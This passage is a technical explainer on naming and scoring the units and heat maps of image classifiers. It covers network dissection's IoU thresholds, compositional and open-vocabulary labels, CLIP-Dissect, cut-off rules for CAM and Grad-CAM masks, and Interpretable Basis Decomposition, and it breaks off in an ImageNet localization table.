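Suppose there are only three images. In the first, a unit's mask covers 40 pixels and a lamp covers 50, with 30 in common, so together they cover 60. The second has no lamp, but the mask covers 20 pixels. In the third, a lamp covers 40 pixels and the mask is empty. The shared area is 30 and the combined area is 60 + 20 + 40 = 120, so the IoU for "lamp" is 0.25. Both the false alarm in the second image and the missed lamp in the third lower the score.

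The sums include only images with at least one label of the same category as c. Without this rule, a sofa unit would score lower for responding to a sofa in an image from the texture collection, which has no object labels.

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If a unit exceeds this threshold for several concepts, they keep only the one with the highest IoU. Several units can have the same name, so Bau and colleagues summarize a layer by counting how many different concepts have a detector.

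Network dissection doesn't use class scores or gradients to name units, so the layers after the one under study could be removed. If someone retrained only the last linear layer for a different set of classes, the class activation maps would change, but every unit would keep its name.

### What the cut-off allows

A cut-off of 0.5 percent keeps, on average, 0.85 of a cell per image in a 13×13 activation map and about one cell in every four images in a 7×7 map. Since active cells usually cluster in patches, a unit's mask is empty for most images. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) took images containing a given concept and measured the best single unit's overlap with the concept in each image. For many images the IoU was 0, often because no activation had passed the cut-off. The IoU for the whole dataset doesn't measure how common such misses are.

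The cut-off also limits the score a unit can reach. Let m be the share of the counted pixels that the unit's mask covers, and f the share that the concept covers. The two regions have at most the smaller share in common, and together they cover at least the larger one. If the concept is larger than the mask, then

IoU ≤ m/f

With m = 0.005, a concept that fills an eighth of the pixels can reach an IoU of at most 0.005 ÷ 0.125 = 0.04, so no unit can count as a detector for it or for any larger concept. The next table follows from the same arithmetic, and its last column gives the share of the unit's mask that must lie on the concept for an IoU of 0.04.

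| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the mask needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.025 | Out of reach |

The 0.04 rule is therefore lenient for small concepts and strict for large ones. A unit can be named after a concept that covers 1 percent of the pixels even if 88 percent of the unit's mask lies elsewhere. The 12 percent that lies on the concept is still far better than chance, since a randomly placed mask would have only 1 percent of its area there.

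The bound is looser for a unit that is active mainly in the images counted for one category, because m is measured only over those images. According to the Broden table, about a tenth of the images have texture labels. If a unit exceeds its cut-off only in those, its mask covers about 5 percent of the counted pixels instead of 0.5 percent, and its IoU can reach 0.04 for any texture, however common. This cannot happen with colours, because every pixel has a colour name, so every image counts and m stays near 0.5 percent. The eleven colours cover an average of 9 percent of the pixels each, so the highest possible IoU for an average colour is about 0.055. A colour that covers more than an eighth of Broden's pixels cannot reach 0.04 and so can never become a label.

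*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a philosophical critique, objects that Bau and colleagues set a surprisingly low threshold without explaining it, and that even their best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3. Because of the bound on IoU, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a unit responds to the wrong things. If a concept covers 5 percent of the pixels, a unit whose mask lies entirely on the concept scores only 0.1. But the objection still holds for small concepts, because a unit can score just above 0.04 even when most of its mask falls outside the concept.

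Bau and colleagues report that using other thresholds changes the number of detectors but not how the networks rank. This supports their comparisons between networks, but it is less help in deciding whether a particular unit deserves the name "lamp".

### Concepts spread over several units

The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 units, far fewer than the concepts in Broden. Fong and Vedaldi argue from such numbers that a network must represent at least some concepts by combinations of units. To test this, they kept Bau and colleagues' cut-off and trained a set of weights for each concept. A cell belongs to the concept's mask if

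Σₖ wₖbₖ > 0

where bₖ is 1 if unit k exceeds its cut-off in that cell and 0 otherwise. Choosing a single unit amounts to setting all the other weights to zero. Fong and Vedaldi trained the weights on one part of Broden and compared the combination with the best single unit on another part, for 682 concepts with outlines.

The combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 76 percent of the concepts in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and 92 percent in the first. Most of the exceptions had few training images or were very small objects. Results were best with 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

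These results show that a layer holds more information about most concepts than its best single unit does. Fong and Vedaldi chose the weights of the combinations to match human outlines, so the results do not show that later layers use those combinations. Both scores also cover only images that contain the concept, so they do not penalize false alarms in other images. Single units are still not arbitrary, because most of the detectors disappeared when Bau and colleagues mixed the units of a layer at random, as a later section describes.

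Fong and Vedaldi also found units that serve several concepts. One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Network dissection would name it after only the highest-scoring animal, which would make the unit seem more specialized than it is.

### Units that respond to several concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced the single-word label with a formula that joins concepts by AND, OR and NOT. One unit received the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They used *beam search* because there are too many possible formulas to try them all. The search keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, extends each by one concept in every possible way, and repeats these steps up to a set length.

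"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" names units with logical formulas that combine concepts. It tests this on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places. The mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts, as in network dissection, and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. The gain was larger for unit 106, which network dissection names "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rises to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten, and the formula includes volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, but excludes football fields. The name "bullring" describes only some of the unit's activity and would mislead anyone who relied on it.

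A higher IoU from a longer formula is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search also includes all the shorter formulas, so the best score can't fall. OR also lets the search add small concepts until their total area is closer to that of the mask, which raises the highest possible IoU. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, therefore warn against judging explanations by IoU alone.

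Mu and Andreas also read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 69 percent of the units had learned a meaningful combination, while 31 percent were *polysemantic*, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated things. Some formulas made sense only after they looked at the images. For example, the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responds to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

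Beam search can miss the best formula because it never returns to options it has dropped. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduces a search that computes upper and lower limits for the IoU of whole groups of formulas and discards a group only if it cannot contain the best one. With formulas of up to three concepts, beam search returned a suboptimal formula for 9 percent of the units in a ResNet, 23 percent in AlexNet and 39 percent in a DenseNet. Where the two searches disagreed, the optimal formulas had only slightly higher IoU, averaging 0.077 instead of 0.073 for ResNet and 0.041 instead of 0.039 for DenseNet.

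A small change in the score can still change what the label means. For one unit, beam search found "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, and the new search found "(white AND table) OR sink", with 0.040. The first formula includes only white sinks, while the second includes sinks of any colour. Another beam search result, "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", suggests that the unit does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms. Broden has no images of ball pits in dining rooms, so the data can't support that part of the formula.

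### Activations below the cut-off

Network dissection and the formulas of Mu and Andreas describe only the top 0.5 percent of a unit's activations, although the network also passes on the lower values. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco found that changing the cut-off changes the labels, and that a lower cut-off favours some categories of concept over others. A layer might therefore look interpretable at one cut-off but not at another. Their method clusters all of a unit's non-zero activations into ranges of values and searches for a formula for each range. They found that some ranges are unspecialized, and that the labels tend to become more specific as activations rise.

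They also report several measures besides IoU. *Detection accuracy* is the share of the labelled area in which the unit's activation falls within the given range. *Activation coverage* is the share of the unit's activity in that range that lies on the labelled area. Together, these two measures distinguish a unit that misses most lamps from one that also responds to many other things, even when both have the same IoU.

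La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used five activation ranges for each of the 512 units in a ResNet-18 trained on Places. With outlines drawn by people, the average IoU was 0.219 for the lowest range and 0.070 for the highest. Low values usually cover more of an image than high ones, and a larger mask can reach a higher IoU for large concepts such as walls or sky, so this difference does not mean that low activations are more meaningful.

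### Labels for concepts missing from Broden

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores poorly if it matches a concept that Broden lacks. *CoSy* (2024), a method for evaluating unit labels, lists this among the main limits of network dissection, along with the restriction to one concept per unit. Adding a concept to Broden is laborious because someone has to outline it in many images.

A segmentation model can draw the outlines instead of people. Bau and colleagues used one in a 2020 version of network dissection, but it could outline only the concepts it had been trained on. La Rosa and Gilpin's open-vocabulary method accepts any list of words. A segmentation model that also handles text marks each concept in the images, and the search for formulas then proceeds as before. If the labels are too coarse, the user can change the list and run the method again. For the highest range of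 activations, the average IoU was 0.079, slightly above the 0.070 with human outlines. However, the automatic outlines can contain errors, and a unit that makes the same errors as the segmentation model would get a high score.

Other methods need no outlines. MILAN, from 2022, trains a model to write captions for the image regions that activate a unit most, using descriptions that people wrote for other units. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoid this training by using CLIP, a model that learned from pairs of images and texts to measure how well a text fits an image. Their method has three steps:

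1. CLIP scores every image in a collection against every word on a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the software reduces each unit's activation map to its average.
3. The unit receives the word whose CLIP scores best match its averages across the images, with most weight on the images that activate it strongly.

Hidden units have no known correct name, so Oikarinen and Weng compared network dissection with CLIP-Dissect on output units, whose correct names are the class names. For a ResNet-18 trained on Places, 267 of the 365 class names also appear in Broden. CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58 percent of the 267 matching units and network dissection for 44 percent, although only network dissection used Broden's labels. The results may not hold for hidden units, because training ties only output units to named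 classes.

CLIP-Dissect has a larger vocabulary than network dissection, but it ignores where in the image a unit activates. Most images that activate an aeroplane unit also show sky, and the average of the activation map does not show which of the two the unit responds to. Network dissection can distinguish them if the labelled outlines separate the aeroplane from the sky. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which gives vision-language models contrasting examples to improve their labels, also averages over position for the ResNet units it tests.

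Like other newer tools, *LINE* (2026) doesn't need a fixed dictionary of labels. It uses a language model and an image generator to improve a unit's label over several rounds, without any training. If a unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several different things, the search may follow only one of them. The method also depends on how well the two models handle the subject, which can be a problem for medical or satellite images.

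Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, criticize network dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect for not testing whether the prediction depends on the named concept. Their own method names combinations of units. A language model proposes 25 concepts for a class, such as "pointy ears" for cats, and CLIP estimates where each appears in the images. The method then finds the combination of units for each concept that best reproduces the network's activations, and tests how the prediction changes when it removes or restores the concept. On 500 ImageNet classes, it ranked first of four methods at restoring the prediction and second at disrupting it. It can only find concepts that the language model proposes, so it may overlook a cue that nobody would associate with the class.

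### Tests of the scores themselves

When a method picks the label with the highest score, the quality of the label depends on the score used. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 ways to score unit labels. They start with a unit that responds to pets and test images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The share of the unit's active images that fit the label, which they call recall, is 1 for "pet" but also for "animal", so it cannot rule out a label that is too general. Precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit. It is 1 for "dog" and "cat" as well as "pet", so a label that is too narrow can still get a perfect score. IoU is 1 only for "pet".

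They turned this idea into two tests. The missing labels test deletes half of a concept's labels at random, and the extra labels test adds random labels to double the total. A useful score should fall in both cases. The table gives the percentage of units whose score fell, averaged over several vision and language models. The last column comes from a separate test on units with known names, where 1 means every correct label scored higher than every wrong one.

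| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Result on units with known names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |

Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests: correlation, IoU, cosine similarity and two measures that combine precision and recall. The others failed mostly because they do not work well for units that are rarely active, as units normally are with a 0.5 percent cut-off. Recall was among the scores that failed, which matters for studies with human raters because asking people whether a label fits a unit's most active images measures only recall.

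Bau and colleagues' choice of IoU is therefore reasonable, but correlation did better on units with known names. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to IoU's cut-off, because turning activations into a yes/no mask discards information and no single cut-off suits all units. Their tests on vision models used ImageNet, Places and a collection of bird photographs, so the size of correlation's advantage might differ with Broden's outlines.

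They also recommend scoring a label on different images from those used to choose it. Network dissection tests 1,197 concepts on Broden and reports the highest IoU on the same images, which favours concepts that fit those images by chance. The risk is greatest for concepts with few images, and it grows with Mu and Andreas's long formulas because a search over many more candidates is more likely to find an accidental match.

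## From heat map to named concept: the top 20 percent and other cut-offs

A heat map has a value at every pixel, so it marks a definite region only after someone chooses a cut-off. Research on CAM, Grad-CAM and network dissection uses at least four cut-offs, two of which contain the number 20 but select different regions. The word printed beside a region, such as "sofa", usually comes from a separate calculation that doesn't use that region's cut-off.

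### Four cut-offs

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, kept only the 20 percent of pixels with the highest values in each heat map, because they needed simple masks to show to human raters. Since this cut-off depends on rank, it keeps about 10,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 photograph, however high or low their values are.

The 20 percent in the CAM paper is a fraction of the map's maximum value. To locate an object, Zhou and colleagues kept the pixels above that threshold and drew a box around the largest connected region. Selvaraju and colleagues did the same for Grad-CAM with 15 percent of the maximum. Under both rules, the selected area can vary from a few pixels to most of the photograph.

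Network dissection also sets its cut-off by rank, keeping the top 0.5 percent of each unit's values across all the Broden images rather than within a single photograph.

The living room example from the section on CAM shows how the results differ. Its map has six cells with positive values. Four are on the sofa (6, 4, 4 and 2) and two are on the lamp (4 and 2.4).

| Rule | What it compares a value with | What it keeps of the living room map |
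|---|---|---|
| Highest 20 percent of pixels | The other values in the same map | Five cells: three sofa, two lamp |
| Above 20 percent of the maximum, largest piece | The peak of the same map | Six cells pass, and the largest piece is the four sofa cells |
| Above 15 percent of the maximum, largest piece | The peak of the same map | The same four sofa cells |
| Top 0.5 percent over the dataset | The same unit's values in all other images | Depends on the other images |

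The rank rule keeps a fifth of the 25 cells, which is five, so it drops the weakest of the six positive cells, the 2 at the bottom of the sofa. The two rules based on the maximum have cut-offs of 1.2 and 0.9, and all six cells pass both. These two rules would differ only for a cell with a value between 0.9 and 1.2. The lamp is then left out because its two cells do not touch the sofa, although it supplied 6.4 of the 22.4 points of positive evidence, or 29 percent. Leaving it out makes sense for someone who wants a box around one object, but the box then only partly explains the high score.

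The dissection rule cannot be applied to the photograph alone. On a 5×5 grid, it keeps an average of one cell per unit in every eight images. Suppose the cut-off is 7 for the sofa unit and 4 for the lamp unit. The sofa unit's mask is then empty, although that unit contributed most of the score. The lamp unit's mask contains the one cell with an activation of 5. The rule selects activations that are unusually high for the unit, and these may not be the ones that mattered for the class.

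### What a fixed area does to a mask

The rank rule always keeps a fifth of the image, so its mask cannot match a region of any other size. If the true region covers a share f of the image, the IoU is at most f/0.2 for regions smaller than a fifth and 0.2/f for larger ones. Even a perfect heat map of a bird that fills 5 percent of the image therefore reaches an IoU of at most 0.25, because at least three quarters of the mask lies off the bird. The limit is also 0.25 for a cathedral that fills 80 percent of the image, because the mask covers only the quarter of the building with the highest heat-map values.

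The problem is worse for maps of single units, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues also displayed this way. The lamp unit is active in only two of the 25 cells. Its top fifth is five cells, so it must include three with a value of zero, and the data don't determine which three of the 23 empty cells to choose. Enlarging the map first helps only partly, because bilinear interpolation spreads the two active cells over about 15 percent of the picture. The rest of the mask, about 5 percent of the picture, still comes from places where the unit did not respond.

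Rules based on the maximum adapt to the size of the region but depend heavily on one value. If the lamp's brightest cell were 40 instead of 4, the cut-off would rise from 1.2 to 8, and the mask would no longer include any of the sofa. The rank rule would still keep three sofa cells.

Three of the rules set their cut-off from a single map, so their masks, like the colours of a rescaled heat map, do not show how strong the evidence was. The dissection cut-off stays the same from image to image, so its masks do reflect that strength.

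Papers also use other cut-offs. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) sets the cut-off midway between a heat map's lowest and highest values, and cites earlier work that used the mean plus one standard deviation. For the living room, these cut-offs are 2.5 and about 2.6, and both keep three sofa cells and the brighter lamp cell. Masks from two papers may differ because of the cut-off rather than the heat maps, so a reader comparing them has to check each paper's rule first.

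### How the dissection cut-off affects names

Unlike CAM and Grad-CAM, network dissection uses the mask to choose the word, naming each unit after the concept its mask overlaps best. In the longer paper on the method, Zhou and colleagues varied the cut-off from 0.25 to 4 percent for the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. Cut-offs stricter than 0.5 percent identified fewer objects, while looser ones named more units after general concepts such as colours and textures. At a loose cut-off, a unit that responds selectively to paintings and another that responds selectively to horses both matched "brown" best.

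Part of this shift follows from the limit on IoU described in the section on network dissection. Enlarging the mask from 0.5 to 4 percent raises that limit for an average colour from about 0.055 to 0.44, so a loose cut-off makes it possible to match large concepts that a strict one nearly rules out. Zhou and colleagues chose the strict cut-off to reveal what is specific about each unit. That is sensible, but it means that "horse" describes the unit's strongest responses and "brown" may describe most of the others.

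A later script, *dissect_all.sh*, which runs network dissection on VGG-16, ResNet-152 and other networks, raises the cut-off from the top 0.5 percent to the top 1 percent but leaves the minimum IoU at 0.04. Doubling the mask's area doubles the highest possible IoU for large concepts, so a concept can cover up to a quarter of the pixels and still qualify as a label, compared with an eighth under the original rule. Counts of detectors from the two settings are therefore not directly comparable.

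### Where the word beside a mask comes from

In the 2018 study, the word captioning a mask, such as "sofa", was chosen before the heat map was computed, not by looking at what lay inside the mask. For explanations from network dissection, the word was the unit's label, assigned from Broden before the network processed the photograph. For the study's own method, it was the name of a concept that a classifier had been trained to recognize in the network's activations. The software then computed a heat map for that unit or concept and kept the top 20 percent as the mask. A cut-off of 10 percent would have made the mask smaller without changing the word.

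The released code follows this order. The instructions for CSAILVision's *IBD* describe one script that trains the set of concepts on Broden and stores it, and another that produces the explanations. They give no cut-off for masks, so the 20 percent figure comes from the paper's description of what raters saw.

The order matters when a label is wrong. If a unit named "lamp" also responds to white vases, the software can put a mask on a vase in a photograph with no lamp and caption it "lamp". The software does not compare the mask with the contents of the photograph, so it cannot flag the mistake.

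*ConEx* (2026) uses the same percentages to filter concepts, not to cut a region out of a heat map. It builds heat maps from concepts that the language model GPT-4o proposes for each class, and discards any concept that appears in less than 15 percent of the class's images or fails a 20 percent threshold for overlap with the object.

### Naming a region by what lies under it

Some studies do name regions by overlap, and the CAM paper is an early example. Zhou and colleagues took 4,675 photographs of ten kinds of scene in which people had outlined every object. They used a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet and trained a new linear classifier for each scene on its averaged activations. This supplied the weights for a CAM. They then listed the objects that most often overlapped the map's high values, next to the objects that were most common in the scene:

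| Dining room: most common | Dining room: most often under high values | Bathroom: most common | Bathroom: most often under high values |
|---|---|---|---|
| wall 0.99 | table 0.96 | wall 1.00 | sink 0.84 |
| chair 0.98 | chair 0.85 | floor 0.85 | faucet 0.80 |
| floor 0.98 | chandelier 0.80 | sink 0.77 | countertop 0.80 |
| table 0.98 | plate 0.73 | faucet 0.74 | toilet 0.72 |
| ceiling 0.75 | vase 0.69 | mirror 0.62 | bathtub 0.70 |
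| window 0.73 | flowers 0.63 | bathtub 0.56 | towel 0.54 |

The overlap figures probably count only photographs that contain the object. Sinks appear in 77 percent of the bathroom photographs, so they could not overlap the high values in 84 percent of all of them. If so, a chandelier overlaps the high values in 80 percent of the dining room photographs that contain one.

Walls, floors and ceilings drop out of the lists, and objects typical of the scene take their place. Walls are in nearly every photograph and cover a large area, so a randomly placed region would usually touch one. Their absence from the lists shows that the high values do not fall at random.

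The lists are weaker evidence about any single object. Plates, vases and flowers stand on tables, and each cell of a coarse map depends on a wide window of the image, so a plate would lie under high values even if the network responded only to the table. Zhou and colleagues also do not specify what value counted as high or how much overlap was required, and they did not hold back any photographs for testing.

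*Deep Visual City Recognition Visualization* (2019) uses a segmentation model instead of the human outlines. Grad-CAM finds the important regions of each photograph, the segmentation model labels the objects in them, and a plot for each class shows whether the regions are skewed towards certain objects. Each plot should be compared with one for whole photographs, as in the CAM paper's lists, because buildings and sky take up much of almost any view of a city.

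In *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026) use the mask to choose the words more directly. They trained nine convolutional networks to sort 4,834 brain scans into three tumour types. They cut each heat map at a percentile that adapts to the image and laid the resulting mask over the Harvard-Oxford atlas, a map of named brain structures. A language model then turned the tumour type, the network's confidence and the structure names into a radiologist-style report.

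Here a different cut-off can change the words in the report, because a larger mask covers more structures. Nguezet and colleagues describe the mask as a step from where the model looked to "what" it identified, but the atlas supplies the name of whatever lies at those coordinates. If the network had responded to the edge of the skull or to a scanning artefact, the report would still name the nearest structure. The masks also depend on more supervision than a plain heat map, because the networks learned to outline tumours from human annotations while learning to classify them.

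### Naming the units behind a score

Overlap cannot distinguish a table from the plate on it, but the network's units might, if one responds to tables and another to plates. In a network with global average pooling (GAP), we can find the most important units for a photograph by sorting them by wₖFₖ, each unit's term in the class score. Network dissection then labels those units with the concepts they respond to.

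As a first step, the CAM paper ranked units by weight alone. The highest-ranked units for "living room" responded to sofas, tables and fireplaces, and those for "classroom" responded to blackboards, chairs and tables. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the network learns something like a "bag of words", in which each class is a collection of parts. The ranking is the same for every photograph, so it describes the class but doesn't explain why a particular photograph received its score.

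The longer dissection paper also used the activations. Zhou and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the averaged activations of a ResNet-152. For each photograph, they ranked the units by weight times activation and cut the map of each top unit at what they call the "top 0.2 activation" in that photograph. The 20 percent masks in the 2018 study may come from this cut-off, although the phrase could also mean 20 percent of the maximum. For a photograph classified as "fishing", the top units were named person, tree, river and water. The classifier labelled a photograph of gardening "cutting vegetables", possibly because a top unit for tables had responded to the ground.

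Selvaraju and colleagues extended the idea to a VGG-16 trained on Places. This network has no single weight for each unit and class, so they sorted the units of the last convolutional layer by αₖ, the averaged gradient. They used the names of the five highest and five lowest units as a text explanation. For "bookstore", the highest units included "book" and "shelf", and the lowest included "sky", "road", "water" and "car". For "waterfall", the words included "water" and "stratified", a texture.

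These texts leave out the activations. A unit with a large αₖ is listed even if it was inactive in the photograph, because αₖ measures how sensitive the class score is to the unit, not whether the unit's concept is present. In a network with GAP, where αₖ is fixed for each class, every photograph classified as a living room would get the same ten words. In one example, the network wrongly classified a scene with no rope as "rope bridge", and the words "water" and "bridge" fitted that classification, as one would expect if the list mostly describes the predicted class.

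The words at the bottom of the list need similar care. Selvaraju and colleagues interpret a negative αₖ as meaning that the absence of the concept raises the score. In a GAP network, an inactive sky unit contributes exactly zero to the "bookstore" score. A photograph without sky scores higher than the same photograph with it, but the missing sky adds no evidence that the room is a bookstore.

A cut-off can also exclude a correct name. Selvaraju and colleagues used only labels with an IoU above 0.05, slightly stricter than the usual 0.04, to suppress unreliable names. For "elevator door", the Grad-CAM map covered a door, but the units that respond to doors did not reach the threshold, so the text explanation omitted the word "door".

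### Interpretable Basis Decomposition

Zhou, Sun and colleagues wanted explanations that were not limited to concepts with a unit of their own. Their method, Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), splits a class's weights into combinations of units that each stand for a concept. Let w be the list of a class's weights, one per unit, and F the list of the units' averages. Apart from the bias b, the class score is w·F, the sum of the products of matching entries. IBD writes the weights as

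w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₘqₘ + r

Each q, called a direction, is a list of the same length as w and belongs to one named concept. The coefficient s is how much of that direction the class weights contain. The residual r is the part of w that the chosen concepts do not reproduce.

The directions come from Broden, in three steps:

1. The software shrinks the human outlines to the size of the activation grid, so that every cell has its own labels.
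2. For each of 660 objects and parts, it trains a classifier that estimates from the activations in one cell whether the concept is present there. Training uses 20 cells without the concept for every cell with it, and returns five times to the negative examples that are hardest to tell apart.
3. It subtracts the mean from the classifier's weights and scales them to length 1. The result is q.

Unlike the combinations of units that Fong and Vedaldi trained, IBD uses the full activations, so no cut-off affects its words.

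The software then chooses concepts for each class one at a time. It tries every candidate, fits the coefficients to make the residual as short as possible, and keeps the candidate with the shortest residual. It then repeats the search with that concept included. Coefficients must be positive, because Zhou, Sun and colleagues found "not a sofa" harder to understand than "sofa". Evidence against a class therefore tends to end up in the residual.

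Substituting the sum for w divides the score in the same way:

S = s₁(q₁·F) + s₂(q₂·F) + … + sₘ(qₘ·F) + r·F + b

Each term is one concept's contribution. In a network with GAP, the rearrangement that produced CAM can be applied to each term separately. If f(i,j) is the list of all units' values in cell (i,j), the first concept's heat map has the value s₁(q₁·f(i,j)) there. Adding the maps of all the concepts and the residual gives the CAM.

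CAM and the dissection explanation are the two extreme cases. CAM leaves the sum undivided, so it has one map. The dissection explanation gives each unit its own direction, with a 1 for that unit and 0 for the rest. Its heat maps are the units' activation maps, and its contributions are the products wₖFₖ.

The living room example shows all three. Its weights for the sofa, lamp and sky units are 1, 0.8 and −0.5, and the units' averages are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.32. Suppose that armchairs in Broden often stand beside lamps, so the classifier for "armchair" uses both the sofa unit and the lamp unit, with the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0). Multiplying this direction by the best coefficient, 1.28, gives (1.024, 0.768, 0) and leaves a residual of (−0.024, 0.032, −0.5), which has length 0.50. A direction for "sofa" that used only the sofa unit would leave a residual of length 0.94, so the search picks "armchair"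 first.

| Explanation | How it divides the score of 0.736 |
|---|---|
| CAM | 0.736, undivided |
| Network dissection | sofa 0.64, lamp 0.256, sky −0.16 |
| IBD with "armchair" | armchair 0.901, residual −0.165 |

Every row adds up to the score, but the last one attributes the result to an armchair in a room that has none. The sum would be exact for any set of directions, even random ones, because the residual includes whatever the directions miss. An exact sum therefore shows that the arithmetic is right, but not whether the concepts are named correctly.

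Real explanations contain similar surprises. For VGG-16, IBD named "airplane" as a main contribution to a correct answer of "crosswalk", and "sofa" to one of "market". Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest that the network may have been right for the wrong reasons. Another possibility is that the concept directions were inaccurate, and the examples alone cannot show which explanation is correct. VGG-16's concept classifiers scored 0.691 on a test of how well they ranked positive cells above negative ones, where 1 is perfect. The classifiers for ResNet-18, which gave more sensible words, scored 0.784.

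For networks without GAP, IBD splits the list of αₖ instead of the class weights. Each photograph then has its own set of concepts, since αₖ changes with the input. The maps add up to the Grad-CAM map before its negative values are set to zero, and they include any error from averaging the gradients.

### How much remains without a name

The paper's opening example is a photograph that a network classified as "topiary garden", a garden with plants cut into shapes. IBD divides the score like this:

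| Concept | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| hedge | 20.99% |
| palm | 7.57% |
| tail | 6.60% |
| brush | 5.72% |
| sculpture | 5.17% |
| sheep | 4.53% |
| flower | 3.44% |
| residual | 45.97% |

"Hedge" is a convincing answer, and its heat map locates evidence that a plain CAM could not label. But the residual is more than twice as large as the contribution from "hedge". A viewer who sees only the three or four strongest concepts, as in the displays for raters, would not know that no named concept accounts for almost half the score.

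The armchair example is a better case than usual. For scene classification with ResNet-50, Zhou, Sun and colleagues report a mean residual of 65.9 percent and conclude that most of the network's behaviour lies outside the explained concepts. They do not define the percentage, and their conclusion depends on the definition. In the armchair example, the residual has 36 percent of the length of the class weights but 13 percent of their squared length, which is the usual measure for dividing a whole into parts at right angles. Its share of the score is −22 percent. The conclusion stands if 65.9 percent is a share of the score. If it is a ratio of lengths, a class with that ratio would have a squared share of about 43 percent, and "most" would be too strong.

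A larger vocabulary would probably reduce the residual, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues warn that the residual might never reach zero, because a network can use visual features that match no human concept. A small residual would not prove that the words are right either. ResNet-18's last layer has 512 units, so any 512 independent directions can reproduce every possible list of weights if negative coefficients are allowed. The residual is informative only because the explanation is limited to a few terms with positive coefficients.

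### Starting from language

IBD needs outlines for every concept, which limits it to Broden's vocabulary. Akash and colleagues' language-anchored decomposition, introduced in the section on network dissection, avoids this by using a language model and CLIP. To find "pointy ears" in a photograph of a cat, it draws a small red circle around one position at a time, typically on a 7×7 grid, and records how well CLIP matches each marked copy to the phrase.

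The method then splits the activations and not the class weights. Let A be a table of activations with one row per cell and one column per unit, for many images of a class. Let C be the table of CLIP scores, with the same rows and one column per concept. The method keeps C fixed and looks for the table D, without negative entries, that gives the closest match in

A ≈ C·D

Each row of D is the combination of units that goes with one concept. Older methods of this type learn C and D together, and a person then names the results, whereas in language-anchored decomposition every column of C has a name from the start.

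To explain a new photograph, the method uses the same D, without CLIP, and finds the non-negative amounts of each concept that best reproduce the activations in every cell. The amounts for "pointy ears" across the grid form that concept's heat map. Akash and colleagues argue that the classifier's own activations therefore determine which proposed concepts remain. They found that the concepts' scores were fairly even before the fit and much more spread out after it.

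The percentages beside these maps are each concept's share of the reconstructed activations, whereas IBD's 20.99 percent for "hedge" is a share of the class score. A background feature that is strongly active but has no weight for the class can therefore get a high percentage here. Akash and colleagues measure relevance separately, with tests that restore and remove concepts, where higher scores are better.

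On 500 ImageNet classes, the method scored 0.973 for restoring and 0.902 for removing. FACE, a 2025 method whose concepts have no names, scored 0.952 and 0.939. Removing named concepts disrupted the prediction slightly less because FACE can use any direction that affects the prediction, including ones that nobody could name. With 100 named concepts per class instead of 25, the removal score rose to 0.956, but the explanation became much harder to read. On photographs of the retina, the named concepts had the higher removal score, 0.954 against 0.863 for FACE. Akash and colleagues attribute this to signs of disease that occupy small, distinct areas.

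They also let the software learn C instead of taking it from CLIP. The predictions stayed the same, but the removal score on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507, so the CLIP maps led to combinations of units that mattered more to the classifier. This does not establish that the individual names are correct. The scores depend only on the numbers in the tables, so swapping the labels "pointy ears" and "whiskers" after the fit would not change them. To check a name, someone has to compare its map with photographs. Akash and colleagues do this for "maple neck", whose map falls on the neck of the instrument in several photographs of electric guitars, but this example covers only one concept and does not measure how often the names are correct.

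## Scores against boxes and outlines drawn by people

Many image collections come with boxes or outlines that people drew around objects, so researchers can score a heat map by how well it matches them. CAM does well on these tests for a method that needs no boxes in training, and Grad-CAM does about as well. But the scores also depend on the classifier's accuracy, the cut-off and the tuning, and a map can score well without matching what the network computed.

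### Boxes on ImageNet

The ImageNet localization test requires a class and a box for each photograph. An answer is correct if the class is right and the box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with a box that a person drew. The top-1 test allows one answer and the top-5 test allows five. The table shows error rates in percent, as reported by Zhou and colleagues for CAM and by Selvaraju and colleagues for Grad-CAM.

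| Network | Heat map | Localization, top-1 | Localization, top-5 | Classification, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, rebuilt | CAM | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.4 |
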